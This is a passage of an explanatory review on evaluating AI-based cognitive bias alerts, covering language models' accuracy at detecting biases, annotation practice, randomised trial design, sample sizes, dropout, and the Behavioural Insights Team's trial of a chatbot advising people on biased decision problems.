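Given ten labelled articles as examples, the models came close to human agreement on which triggers an article contained. They were much worse at marking the passages where the triggers appeared, which matters for bias alerts because a manager can check an explanation only if it points to the right words. No model got an article's full set of triggers right more than 13% of the time, whereas the two annotators matched each other 36% of the time.

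The models often flagged a bias because of words that tend to accompany its trigger. On average, they found negativity bias in 39 articles, while the settled labels had it in 23. In one article with no triggers, all six models marked a sentence as authority bias when it cited a public health agency for a fact. Authority bias requires a credential to take the place of evidence. A tool that reads business memos could make the same mistake with "we have already spent R$200,000, but that is irrelevant now", which mentions a sunk cost in order to disregard it.

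These results may understate what the models can do, because the models received one-line definitions while the annotators had a full codebook. The task also differs from that of a bias alert, because a trigger in a text may bias readers even if the writer reasoned well, and a biased writer may produce a text with no triggers. Fettach and De Bie left out confirmation bias for a related reason. It depends on what a particular reader already believes, so it can't be identified from a passage alone.

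Lemieux and colleagues did include confirmation bias, and their results from March 2025 look far better. With detailed instructions, their model classified 96% to 100% of 4,321 texts correctly, depending on the bias. In a second test, on circular reasoning, it classified all 373 texts correctly with detailed instructions and 209 with a simple instruction.

The main reason for caution about Lemieux and colleagues' results is that annotators saw the model's answer and judged whether it was correct, instead of labelling the text first. They rejected many of the answers the model gave with simple instructions, so they were not approving everything. But they had learned to recognise each bias by its logical pattern, and the model's detailed instructions described such patterns too, so the annotators may have favoured answers that followed those patterns. Lemieux and colleagues report no figure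 for agreement between annotators. Most texts in the second test contained no bias, and the accuracy figures don't show how many of the biased texts the model caught.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, also had people check a model's labels. They used a language model to label 1,532 comments that AI accounts had posted in an online debating forum for eight biases. Two annotators reviewed 400 of the labels. Agreement (kappa) was 0.835 between the annotators, and 0.895 and 0.920 between the model and each annotator.

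Having people check a model's labels can raise their agreement even if they understand the biases no better, because the labels act as anchors. Suppose 70 of 100 memos are clear cases and 30 are doubtful. Two people who label them independently might agree on all the clear cases and half the doubtful ones, 85 in total. If both see the model's label first and accept it whenever they are unsure, they agree on all 100. When half the memos are biased, kappa rises from 0.70 to 1.

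Jaidka and Ahmed also used the annotators' comments to improve the instructions and then tested the model on the same 400 cases, so they rightly describe the resulting accuracy as an upper bound. The first round was still useful because it exposed specific faults, such as flagging writers who only described someone else's bias. Their kappa of 0.835 may be higher than the 0.53 in BAIT partly because the texts and biases differed, but the checking procedure makes the higher figure weak evidence that people would agree independently.

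Correctly predicting a person's choice does not show that the choice was biased. In Pilli and Nallur's study, GPT-4.1 predicted 48% to 76% of choices correctly, depending on the problem. A coin toss would get about 50% right. When the researchers replaced the participants' side of the earlier conversation with random text, accuracy barely changed. The model therefore seems to have predicted what people tend to do in a given situation, not how one person's reasoning would go wrong.

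In the same study, the researchers used the models to simulate groups of participants. Real people showed no significant bias in six of the twelve combinations of problem and conversation. GPT-4.1 showed bias in three of those six under a neutral instruction, and in five when told to act like someone highly susceptible to bias. This was a simulation, not a detection test, but it suggests that tool designers should check whether their instructions make a model over-report bias.

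### When the model doing the flagging is biased

A model's own biases can affect its alerts. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three older models each problem twice, once with a feature that might bias them and once without, and measured the difference. This method works better with a model than with a person because the model can start the second version with no memory of the first. When the models compared two items, their choice depended on the order they appeared in in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 and 66% for Qwen2.5.

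Supplying the right method may not remove a bias. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had three older models choose how much stock to order before demand was known. People tend to order too little of high-margin products and too much of low-margin ones, and the models did the same. The errors continued even when the researchers supplied the formula for the best order. GPT-4 strayed from the best order by up to 70% more than people had in earlier studies, while GPT-4o came close to the best order.

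Neither study tested bias alerts, and newer models may behave differently. A tester can check a tool directly by submitting each memo twice, the second time with the options reversed or an irrelevant number changed. If the alert appears for only one version, it depends on something that should not matter. Even an alert that appears for both versions may be wrong.

### Building a reliable set of labels

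At least two people should label each decision independently, without seeing the tool's output or knowing how the decision turned out. Knowing that a project failed makes the original reasoning look worse than it was. The labellers need written rules with examples of what does and does not count as bias, and an "insufficient information" option for when they can't tell from the file whether the decision was biased. A third person can resolve disagreements, but the tester should calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between labellers, from the original labels.

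The sample must include decisions that the tool did not flag, because labelling only the flagged ones measures precision but not how many biased decisions the tool missed. Suppose a tool flags 32% of a large company's decisions, as in the table, and the tester labels 100 flagged and 100 unflagged decisions chosen at random. If 50 of the flagged decisions and 6 of the unflagged ones are biased, the tool's estimated sensitivity is about 80%.

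That estimate is uncertain because it relies on only six missed cases. The 95% Wilson interval for 6 out of 100 runs from about 3% to 12%, which would put sensitivity between 65% and 89% even if the precision were known exactly. A larger sample of 400 unflagged decisions, 24 of them biased, would narrow the sensitivity range to between 73% and 85%.

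## What does a control group add, and how should a trial be built?

A before-and-after study shows how much people's answers changed after an alert. To find out how much they would have changed anyway, a tester needs a randomly assigned control group. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups at the start, and a significance test accounts for those. Drift, regression to the mean and the effect of answering twice occur in both groups, so they cancel out when the tester subtracts one group's result from the other's.

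Balla and Setzer tested their error-history tool this way, in an experiment published in November 2025. They asked 97 university students 30 questions about country populations, river lengths and mountain heights, each with a map to help. For every answer, the students also gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true figure. After 15 questions, 51 randomly chosen students saw a page of feedback on their own errors, while the other 46 saw a page that only invited them to take a break. Everyone then answered 15 new questions, and the more accurate students had a better chance of winning a prize.

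The main figure on the feedback page was the student's mean percentage error. The program subtracted the true figure from each estimate, divided the difference by the true figure and averaged the results, keeping the plus and minus signs. A student with a mean error of +50% tends to guess 50% too high, and should multiply the next estimate by two-thirds.

The mean error moved in the right direction for 82.4% of the students who saw the feedback and for 54.3% of those who saw the blank page. The feedback therefore accounts for about 28 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 46), much less than the first figure alone would suggest.

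### Why a smaller bias may not mean better estimates

Mean percentage error measures bias. It can be zero for someone whose estimates are all far off, if the high ones balance the low ones. To measure accuracy, Balla and Setzer used the mean absolute percentage error, which ignores whether each estimate is high or low, so errors can't cancel.

Accuracy improved for 64.7% of the students with feedback and 52.2% of those without. The reported p-value of 0.148 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.22. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −7 to 32 percentage points, so this experiment alone can't rule out slight harm or a large benefit.

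An invented student shows how the two measures come apart. This student overestimates populations by 60% and gets rivers and mountains exactly right.

| | Populations | Rivers | Mountains | Mean error | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before feedback | +60% | 0% | 0% | +20% | 20% |
| Divides every estimate by 1.2 | +33% | −17% | −17% | 0% | 22% |
| Corrects only populations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

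Dividing every estimate by 1.2 removes the bias completely but makes the estimates slightly less accurate. Eleven of the 51 real students moved their mean error in the right direction without becoming more accurate, and five of those eleven had overcorrected their population estimates.

A simple automatic correction also divides every estimate by the same number. When Balla and Setzer applied one to the blank-page group's second set of answers, only 26.1% of those students were more accurate than in their first set, compared with 52.2% without the correction. A separate correction for each type of question brought the figure to 50.0%, about the same as no correction. *Feeding-Back Error Patterns to Stimulate Self-Reflection versus Automated Debiasing of Judgments* (Balla, Setzer and Schulz, 2023), an earlier account of the system, gives such false corrections as a limit on the benefits of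 automatic debiasing.

The students with feedback did better than either correction rule, and Balla and Setzer conclude that people apply feedback wisely and selectively. The students clearly beat the cruder rule, but their lead of about 15 points over the other has an interval from −5 to 34. Both rules were also weak comparisons, because each relied on 15 answers or fewer per student, and one or two extreme errors could reverse the direction of the correction. More direct evidence of selective use is that 62.7% of students with feedback made their largest correction on the type of question where they had been least accurate, compared with 43.5% of students without feedback. This difference is suggestive at best (two-sided p ≈ 0.07).

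The ranges gave a clearer result. Of the students whose ranges had contained the truth less than half the time, 68.3% widened them after feedback, compared with 34.3% after the blank page. People who are too sure of themselves need wider ranges, although a wider range can still be too narrow.

A second experiment tested 61 people on questions about distances, calories and famous buildings. Accuracy improved for 75.0% of those who got feedback and 44.8% of those who did not, but the first experiment's result for ranges did not recur. Pooling the two experiments gives a difference in accuracy of about 20 points, with an interval from 5 to 35. So the feedback probably makes people more accurate, at least on new questions of the same kind a few minutes later.

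### What should the control group see?

Because the control group saw a blank page, the trial can't show which part of the feedback worked. Besides the mean error, the feedback page listed the student's 15 answers beside the correct ones. A student who sees that every river was longer than expected can adjust without looking at the mean error. To isolate the effect of the mean error, the tester would have to show the control group the correct answers too.

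Bias alerts raise the same problem. Suppose a tester randomly assigns people who have recommended continuing a failing project to four groups. The percentages in this example are invented.

| What the group sees | Share who change their recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| No message | 5% |
| Sham alert | 8% |
| Bias alert without an explanation | 12% |
| Bias alert with an explanation | 15% |

The explained alert beats no message by 10 points. A company deciding whether to buy the tool needs this comparison. The other groups show where the 10 points come from. A sham alert has the length and tone of a bias alert but no diagnosis. It might read, "The system has finished reviewing your recommendation. Decisions of this kind can have serious consequences. Please read both options again before you continue." In this example, pausing and looking again adds 3 points, learning that the decision appears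 biased adds 4, and the explanation adds 3. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment with three such groups, who saw no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation.

A sham alert also controls for what people expect of AI. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, and the researchers pretended that AI was helping in two of the three rounds. The students expected to do better with the fake AI, but their speed, accuracy and ratings of the mouse stayed the same. Expectations may affect decisions more than clicking. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) cites an experiment in which high expectations of a sham AI led people to take more risks, and risk-taking is the behaviour that the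 ABI tool tries to change. A company can do without a sham group, since it will get the effect of expectations along with the tool, but a researcher needs one to credit the diagnosis with any improvement.

### Withholding alerts at random

A company that already uses a tool can run a trial on its everyday decisions. The tool checks every decision as usual, but each time it would raise an alert, the software randomly either shows the alert or records it silently. Every decision in the comparison has therefore met the tool's criteria for an alert. With this design, everyone in the ABI experiment would still have started at 0, including the control group, whose second scores would have shown any change that occurred without an alert.

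Hospitals have run similar trials. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) studied 5,060 patients with a sudden loss of kidney function who were taking drugs that might make it worse. Doctors received alerts for a random half of the patients. Doctors stopped at least one of the drugs within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients with an alert and 55.9% of those without. A hospital with no control group might have credited the alerts with all 61.1%, when they had added about 5 percentage points.

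Withholding flags is risky because managers may take the absence of a flag as approval. The tester should tell everyone beforehand that the tool will not flag some biased decisions, and should not withhold flags on any decision where a mistake could ruin the company.

The software can randomise each decision separately, or assign each manager to receive alerts or not for the whole trial. Randomising by decision is more precise because it compares managers with themselves, but what a manager learns from one alert may affect later decisions made without alerts. Randomising by manager avoids this unless managers discuss the alerts with each other. If they do, the company may have to randomise whole teams.

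Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, randomised individual clinicians in 15 Nairobi clinics to test AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a red alert for serious problems. The tool was available to 57 clinicians. For another 49 it ran in "shadow mode", logging the alerts it would have raised without showing them. Comparison with this log revealed that, in the first month, visits ended with an unresolved red alert only slightly less often in the group that could see the alerts. The clinic managers realised that clinicians were ignoring good advice and began coaching them.

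Over the study, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the errors in advance. Such learning would help patients, but it can mislead an analyst who compares only flagged decisions. Suppose each group makes 100 decisions. In the control group, the tool silently flags 45, and people correct 15 of these unprompted, leaving 30 biased. In the alert group, people have learned to avoid the ten easiest errors, so the tool flags only 35, and they correct 10 of these, leaving 25. The control group corrects 33% of its flagged decisions and the alert group only 29%, so the alerts appear to do harm, even though the alert group makes fewer biased decisions overall. A tester who randomises by person should therefore compare all decisions, including those the tool never flagged.

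### Why learning spoils a crossover

In a crossover trial, each participant works both with and without the tool, in random order. Each person is compared with themselves, as in a before-and-after study, but drift over time no longer favours the tool. The design works well for treatments whose effects wear off quickly.

A bias alert with an explanation is supposed to teach managers something they can still use without the tool. Suppose managers make biased recommendations 50% of the time before using the tool and 30% of the time with it. When they lose the tool after a month, the rate rises to 35%, because they remember some of what they learned.

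| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool first | 30% (with tool) | 35% (without) |
| Tool second | 50% (without) | 30% (with tool) |

The average is 30% with the tool and 42.5% without it, so the trial's estimate of the tool's benefit is 12.5 points. The first month alone shows that the true benefit to a newcomer is 20 points. A crossover trial underestimates the benefit more when people learn more from the tool.

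Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues rejected alternation for this reason in their 2026 trial of AI Consult, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, and assigned each of 103 clinicians to one condition for the whole trial. But carryover isn't inevitable. Wilson and colleagues looked for it and found no sign that their alerts had less effect as doctors saw more of them. However, those alerts were about particular drugs for particular patients, and contained less that a doctor could use elsewhere.

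For bias alerts, a better plan is to give the tool to a random half of the managers for a month and then take it away. Comparing the two groups during the first month shows the tool's effect while managers have it. In the second month, when nobody has it, any remaining difference between the groups is carryover, which is useful for trainers to know about.

### Testing the first questionnaire

A control group cancels out the effect of the first questionnaire only if that effect is the same in both groups. It may differ, because rating both options out of ten may make someone more likely to take in an alert shortly afterwards. In everyday use, nobody will fill in a questionnaire first.

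The Solomon four-group design tests whether answering the first questionnaire itself affects the results. The tester randomises twice, once for the alert and once for the first questionnaire, which produces four groups: questionnaire and alert, alert only, questionnaire only, and neither. Everyone answers the final questions. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed ten studies with this design. In one, Norwegian students trained as sex educators for their peers, and researchers later asked those who were already sexually active whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex.

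| | Answered the first questionnaire | Did not answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 70% | 43% |
| No training | 51% | 52% |
| Difference | +19 points | −9 points |

An ordinary two-group trial with a first questionnaire would have shown that the training raised condom use by 19 points. Without the questionnaire, the training showed no sign of a benefit. The researchers thought the questions had made students reflect on their own behaviour. But one group had only 49 people, and after a year the pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant. This study was also the only clear case among the ten, and McCambridge and colleagues conclude there is too little good evidence to say whether such effects are a real problem.

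The analysis has two steps, as in *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults*, a trial of a tool to help people decide about vaccination. Analysts first check whether the treatment's effect depends on the questionnaire, then combine the groups only if it doesn't appear to.

French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, recommend the design only when there are several signs that measurement could bias the results, because it needs many more people. They warn that measurement becomes a problem when it resembles the treatment. This applies to bias alerts, since both a rating form and an alert ask people to reconsider their choice. They also suggest the simpler solution of dropping the first questionnaire and relying on large random groups being similar at the start. That would suit most trials of bias alerts, because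 the person's original recommendation already provides a baseline and the tool needs it anyway.

### Measuring a bias that shows only across groups

Anchoring and framing show only in comparisons between people who saw different versions of a problem. To find out whether a tool reduces these biases, a tester therefore has to randomise both who gets the tool and which version each person sees.

The sunk-cost problem with two versions, R$200,000 or R$20,000 already spent, works the same way. Suppose these shares finally recommend continuing:

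| | R$200,000 spent | R$20,000 spent | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| With the tool | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

The gap between versions measures the bias, so the tool has reduced the bias by 20 − 8 = 12 points. Statisticians call this difference between gaps an interaction. The same calculation shows the questionnaire's influence in a Solomon design.

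If the figures with the tool had been 45% and 25%, many people would have changed their recommendations, but the gap would still be 20 points. The tool would have made everyone more inclined to cancel without making them less sensitive to money already spent. A tester who looked only at the R$200,000 version would have judged the tool a success. The gap can also shrink because the tool frightens nearly everyone into cancelling. The figures might then be 4% and 2%, which leaves little room for a gap. Adding a problem where continuing is clearly right would reveal whether the tool makes people cancel when they shouldn't.

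The estimate must include everyone's final recommendation, whether or not the tool flagged them, because the version they saw affects who gets flagged. It also needs a large sample because it combines four percentages, each with its own margin of error. With 100 people in each group, the 12-point reduction would have an interval from about −7 to 31. A trial with a good chance of detecting it would need about 530 people in each group, or more than 2,100 in all.

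### How many people does a trial need?

To choose a sample size, the tester needs the result expected without the alert, the smallest improvement worth detecting, and two conventions: a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting that improvement). Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a formula for comparing two percentages, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups and the conventions produce the number 7.85:

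people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose 5% of people change their recommendation without an alert, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 15% with one. The part in square brackets is 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.175. The squared difference between the two rates is 0.10², or 0.01. The trial therefore needs 7.85 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 138 people per group, 276 in total. Another common formula, in *Statistical primer*, gives 141 per group, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.

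Those 276 must all be people the tool flags. In the ABI experiment, it flagged 101 of the 154 participants analysed. At that rate, the tester would need about 420 participants to find 276, and more to allow for dropouts.

Small differences take large samples to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. In the earlier example with four groups, the explanation raised the share from 12% to 15%, and detecting that would take about 2,000 people per group. Naqvi and colleagues warn that comparisons between two active treatments tend to show much smaller effects than comparisons with no treatment, and that studies comparing active treatments are often far too small. They also advise treating published effects as upper limits, since small studies reach significance mainly when they overestimate the effect. For the same reason, a tester shouldn't base the expected improvement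 on a promising pilot.

Because one manager's decisions are not independent, a tester who collects m decisions from each manager needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many decisions, where r measures how alike one manager's decisions are, from 0 to 1. With 20 decisions per manager and r = 0.3, the multiplier is 6.7, so each group needs about 925 decisions, from 47 managers, instead of 138.

A trial that is too small is usually inconclusive. Gan (2025) explains in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that a non-significant result may mean either that there is no effect or that the study was unable to detect it, and the test can't distinguish the two. For example, Balla and Setzer's first accuracy result was 64.7% against 52.2%, with around 50 people per group, but a new trial would need about 240 per group to detect a difference of that size.

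### Fixing the main outcome and counting everyone

A trial of a bias alert can measure choices, ratings, confidence, recognition and opinions. If the alert does nothing and the tester runs seven independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 30% chance that at least one will be significant. Balla and Setzer tested seven hypotheses without naming a main one, and four were significant. After a strict correction for seven tests, the result on selective correction would no longer be significant, but the other three would be. Those three include their central result, the shift in mean error, so multiple testing doesn't explain it.

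The usual protection is to choose one main outcome, decide when to measure it and how to analyse it, and deposit the dated plan in a public registry, all before the trial starts. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current checklist for reports of randomised trials, lists the registration details and where to find the protocol and analysis plan among the items to report.

The 2026 trial of AI Consult shows why the main outcome should be chosen in advance. Experts judged that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. But Agweyu and colleagues had chosen treatment failure within 14 days as their main outcome, and this did not differ significantly (2.2% of patients with the tool, 2.0% without). A supplier free to choose the main outcome afterwards would have emphasised the better notes. For a bias alert, the main outcome should normally be the share of final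 recommendations that are better by the stated standard.

The tester should also analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who closed the alert unread. Leaving those people out can make a useless alert look good. Suppose each group has 100 careful people, of whom 14 will change their minds with or without an alert, and 40 hasty people who never do. If the alert has no effect, 14 of 140 people in each group change their minds, or 10%. But if the hasty people close the alert unread and the tester drops them, the alert group's figure rises to 14 of 100, or 14%. The control group's figure stays at 10%, because its hasty people had no alert to close and the tester can't identify them.

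Users often ignore advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts in the AI Consult trial found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Agweyu and colleagues still counted patients in the tool's group when their clinicians ignored alerts, so the result reflects the tool as clinicians used it.

People who leave before the final question are harder to deal with because they have no result. If an irritating alert drives away the people most attached to their choice, those who remain will look more open-minded than the control group. Dropout was unequal in a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy. A tester should report how many people left each group and recalculate the result as if everyone who left the alert group had kept their original recommendation. If 21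 of 140 people in the alert group changed their minds, 99 did not and 20 left, the cautious figure is 15% (21 of 140), not 17.5% (21 of 120).

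## Do people decide better when an AI points out or corrects a bias?

People decided better in an online trial that the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) ran in August 2025, but mainly when the AI could give them the answer. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports results for 3,793 adults in the UK and the United States, who worked through four problems that each tend to produce a bias, and then two moral dilemmas.

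BIT randomly assigned people to four groups:

- No AI: people answered on their own.
- Optional AI: people could ask a chatbot called Pip for help.
- Required AI: people had to send Pip at least one message before they could answer.
- Reflective AI: people also had to send a message, but BIT had instructed Pip to ask questions that would help them think, and not to give answers.

Pip ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and already had the text of each problem, so people could just type "Please help with this question". Each problem came in two versions, and BIT also randomised which one each person saw. The difference in answers between the two versions measures the bias.

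### The four problems

In the sunk-cost problem, people imagined that they had booked a hotel room for their club's annual meeting and that the local library then offered a better room for free. Half imagined having paid the hotel a non-refundable $300 (or £300), while the other half imagined having paid a $30 deposit and still owing $270. The library is the better choice in both versions.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. Participants played a taxi driver taking a passenger to the airport. An accurate app reported that drivers arrive late 15% of the time on the express route and 11% of the time on the industrial route. The driver took the industrial route, and the passenger either caught the flight or missed it. Participants then chose a route for the next airport trip. The industrial route is still the better choice even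 if the first passenger missed the flight, because one bad journey hardly changes the odds.

To test anchoring, BIT asked people whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below a number it described as random, either 100 or 50,000. People then estimated the true figure, which is about 9,900.

A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than another and makes that other option look better. People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online bundle for $125. Half also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for $125.

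| Gap between the two versions | No AI | Optional AI | Required AI | Reflective AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost (share who keep the hotel) | 29 points | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias (share who choose the express route) | 32 points | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring (median estimate of births) | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy (share who choose the cheap subscription) | 10 points | 18 | 30 | 17 |

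Required AI significantly reduced the first three biases and increased the decoy effect. Optional AI significantly reduced only anchoring and also increased the decoy effect. Reflective AI produced no statistically significant changes.

Required AI improved people's choices in both versions, as well as narrowing the gaps. According to BIT's regression estimates, about 32% of people who had paid $300 kept the hotel with required AI, compared with 52% without AI. Among those who had paid $30, the shares were 16% and 23%.

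The 29-point gap probably overstates the effect of the sunk-cost fallacy, though. People who had paid $300 owed the hotel nothing more, while people who had paid $30 would have to pay another $270. Someone who mildly prefers the hotel, perhaps to avoid telling every member about a new venue, has a better reason to keep it when it costs nothing extra. The R$200,000 and R$20,000 versions of the delayed-project problem avoid this by keeping the remaining cost the same.

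### Getting the answer and noticing the bias

BIT's instructions for optional and required AI let Pip help people fully, including by giving its best guess. In the sunk-cost problem, Pip advised that the library was better regardless of the money already spent. Someone who followed this advice would choose well without having to notice any bias towards the hotel.

The births question shows this most clearly. Among people who saw the number 100, the median estimate was about 590 without AI and about 8,800 when they were required to use it. People could not have learned the right figure just by resisting the anchor, so most of them presumably got it from Pip. A search engine could have helped in the same way.

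The answers to the sunk-cost and taxi problems follow from the text, and anybody can look up the answer to the births question. A manager deciding whether to continue a delayed project can't find the answer in either way and has to rely on estimates that may be wrong. The trial is good evidence that people take sound advice from an AI, but much weaker evidence that the AI made them less prone to bias, which is what a bias alert is supposed to do.

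### Why the decoy effect grew

The magazine problem has no correct answer, since some people want a printed magazine and others don't. The error is letting an option that nobody should want affect the choice between the other two.

Without AI, adding the decoy cut the share of people who chose the cheap subscription from about 78% to 68%. The share who chose the bundle did not rise, although earlier studies would predict that it would, which implies that about a tenth of people chose the decoy itself. When people were required to use AI, adding the decoy cut the share who chose the cheap subscription from about 85% to 55%.

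BIT doesn't know exactly why, but found a likely cause when testing Pip. With only two options, Pip could describe the problem as "price anchoring", with the expensive option as the anchor. This description, which BIT considers a misuse of the concept, made the bundle look like a trick and the cheap subscription look sensible.

With the decoy present, Pip could correctly identify it and explain that it pushes people towards the bundle. Pip then recommended the bundle as the most logical choice "based on a direct comparison". But comparing the bundle directly with the decoy is what makes the decoy work. Pip's advice therefore favoured the cheap subscription in the version without the decoy and the bundle in the version with it, which widened the gap.

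Pip named the correct bias in the version with the decoy, so a tester of bias alerts who checked only the diagnosis would have missed this failure. Testers also need to check that the tool's recommendation stays the same when the decoy is removed.

### When the AI only asked questions

Reflective AI was the closest of the four conditions to a bias alert. BIT told Pip to focus on "how to think, not what to think" and allowed it to name and explain common decision-making traps. For example, it could ask people what they were assuming or what a successful outcome would look like.

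The gaps for sunk cost and outcome bias were six or seven points smaller than without AI, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% interval for sunk cost runs from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of 3, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

With reflective AI, the gap between people who had paid $300 and those who had paid $30 shrank because more of the $30 group made the worse choice, keeping the hotel. Their share rose from 23% without AI to 30% with it, a statistically significant increase. In the $300 group, about 53% kept the hotel, much the same as without AI.

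The taxi problem shows a similar pattern. After a missed flight, about 65% of people chose the slower-to-arrive express route without AI, and 66% did with reflective AI. After a smooth journey, the figures were 33% and 41%. (These figures follow BIT's written description, because its regression table seems to label the two versions of the problem the wrong way round.) On the births question, people who saw the number 100 gave a median estimate of about 300 with reflective AI, which is even further from the truth than 590.

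Open questions may have made people doubt correct answers. For example, asking someone who has sensibly chosen the free library room to consider the opposite perspective gives them a reason to reconsider. This is only a guess, because BIT did not test why reflective AI had these effects.

Reflective AI did change answers to the two moral dilemmas, which asked whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train onto a side track or by pushing a man in front of it. Far more people approve of switching than of pushing, and reflective AI reduced the gap by about 14 points. BIT suggests that it made people consider how similar the cases are. But as BIT also points out, some moral theories treat the two acts differently, so more consistent answers aren't necessarily better.

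The results fit the earlier experiment by Wyszynski and colleagues, in which a version of ChatGPT that prompted reflection brought no extra benefit. However, neither study tested an alert about bias in a particular choice. Pip's questions came before people answered and could apply to almost any decision. A specific diagnosis might work where general encouragement to reflect does not, and researchers could test this by adding a trial group that receives such a diagnosis.

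### How dropout could distort the results

Pip took one to ten seconds to reply, and many people lost patience. The typical participant finished in six minutes without AI and in nearly ten with required or reflective AI.

| | Started | Finished | Share who finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1,301 | 1,225 | 94% |
| Optional AI | 1,285 | 1,072 | 83% |
| Required AI | 1,301 | 908 | 70% |
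| Reflective AI | 1,221 | 791 | 65% |

BIT analysed only people who finished, and excluded the fastest 5% in each group. Finishers were younger than those who left, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income. The four groups of finishers still looked similar in characteristics such as age and education, but they may have differed in traits BIT did not measure, such as patience, which could easily affect how carefully people answer.

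BIT calculated Lee bounds, the largest and smallest effects the AI could have had given the dropout. The method assumes that anyone who finished with the AI would also have finished without it, so the group without AI includes extra people who would have left if they had had to use Pip. Nobody knows who they are, so the analyst removes the right number of people from that group in two different ways, once to make the AI's effect look as large as possible and once to make it look as small as possible.

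A rough calculation for sunk costs shows how dropout could affect the result. If 94% finish without AI and 70% with required AI, about 26 of every 100 people who finished without AI would have dropped out had they been required to use it. Among those who finished without AI, 52 of every 100 who had paid $300 kept the hotel, compared with 23 of every 100 who had paid $30. If the 26 likely dropouts in the $300 group all kept the hotel, and the 26 in the $30 group all chose the library, removing them leaves 26 of 74 people keeping the hotel in the $300 group (35%) and 23 of 74 in the $30 group (31%). The gap without AI would then be 4 points, smaller than the 16 points with required AI, and the AI would appear to have increased the bias.

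BIT's own bounds also show that some effects could shrink a lot or even reverse. But the worst case is far-fetched, because it requires Pip to have driven away only people who would keep the hotel in one version and only people who would choose the library in the other.

A second analysis makes dropout a less likely explanation. BIT also analysed everyone who answered each problem, including the fastest people and those who left later. For sunk costs, this covered 4,412 of the 5,108 people who started, and the gap shrank by 12.7 points instead of 13.1. For outcome bias, it shrank by 18.7 points instead of 22. Dropout may have exaggerated the benefits of required AI, but it probably did not create them. It casts more doubt on the results for reflective AI, where the effects were small and dropout was highest.

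### Training people before they decide

Researchers tried to teach people about their biases long before chatbots existed. Of the 100 experiments in the review by Fasolo and colleagues, 32 tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and six combined them. None compared the two approaches directly. Only five of the 32 debiasing experiments were in the field, and the average debiasing study had 232 participants.

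The review includes examples of warnings and feedback that worked, such as a warning that improved decisions about restocking inventory. But Fasolo and colleagues left out studies in which the best option depends on personal preferences, including preferences about risk. The best option in the ABI problem arguably depends on such preferences, so the successes in the review are a poor guide to whether ABI's alerts work.

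*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports some of the most encouraging results. In two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video about three biases or play a detective game lasting about an hour. The video defined each bias, gave examples and suggested ways to counter it. The game also led players into biased judgements, then told them how biased they had been and gave them practice questions with immediate feedback. The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error, and the second covered anchoring and two other biases.

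| Reduction in bias score | Right after training | Two or three months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

About 240 people completed the training session in each experiment, and just over 190 completed the later test. The experiments had no untrained group, so the reductions in bias could partly reflect practice at taking the tests. The game worked better than the video overall, and this comparison is more reliable because it was randomised.

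The video reduced bias less than the game did, but it taught people more about biases. In the first experiment, scores for recognising biases and telling them apart rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 with the video, and from 36 to 59 with the game. If Morewedge and colleagues had measured only knowledge, they would have chosen the video. A company that judges a month of bias alerts by quizzing its managers could make this mistake.

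### A test with no reminder of bias

People may use what they have learned only when a test reminds them of it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tried to rule this out in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, with 290 graduate students at the HEC Paris business school. The students played the first of the two games and, in a regular class, worked on a business case that nobody linked to the training.

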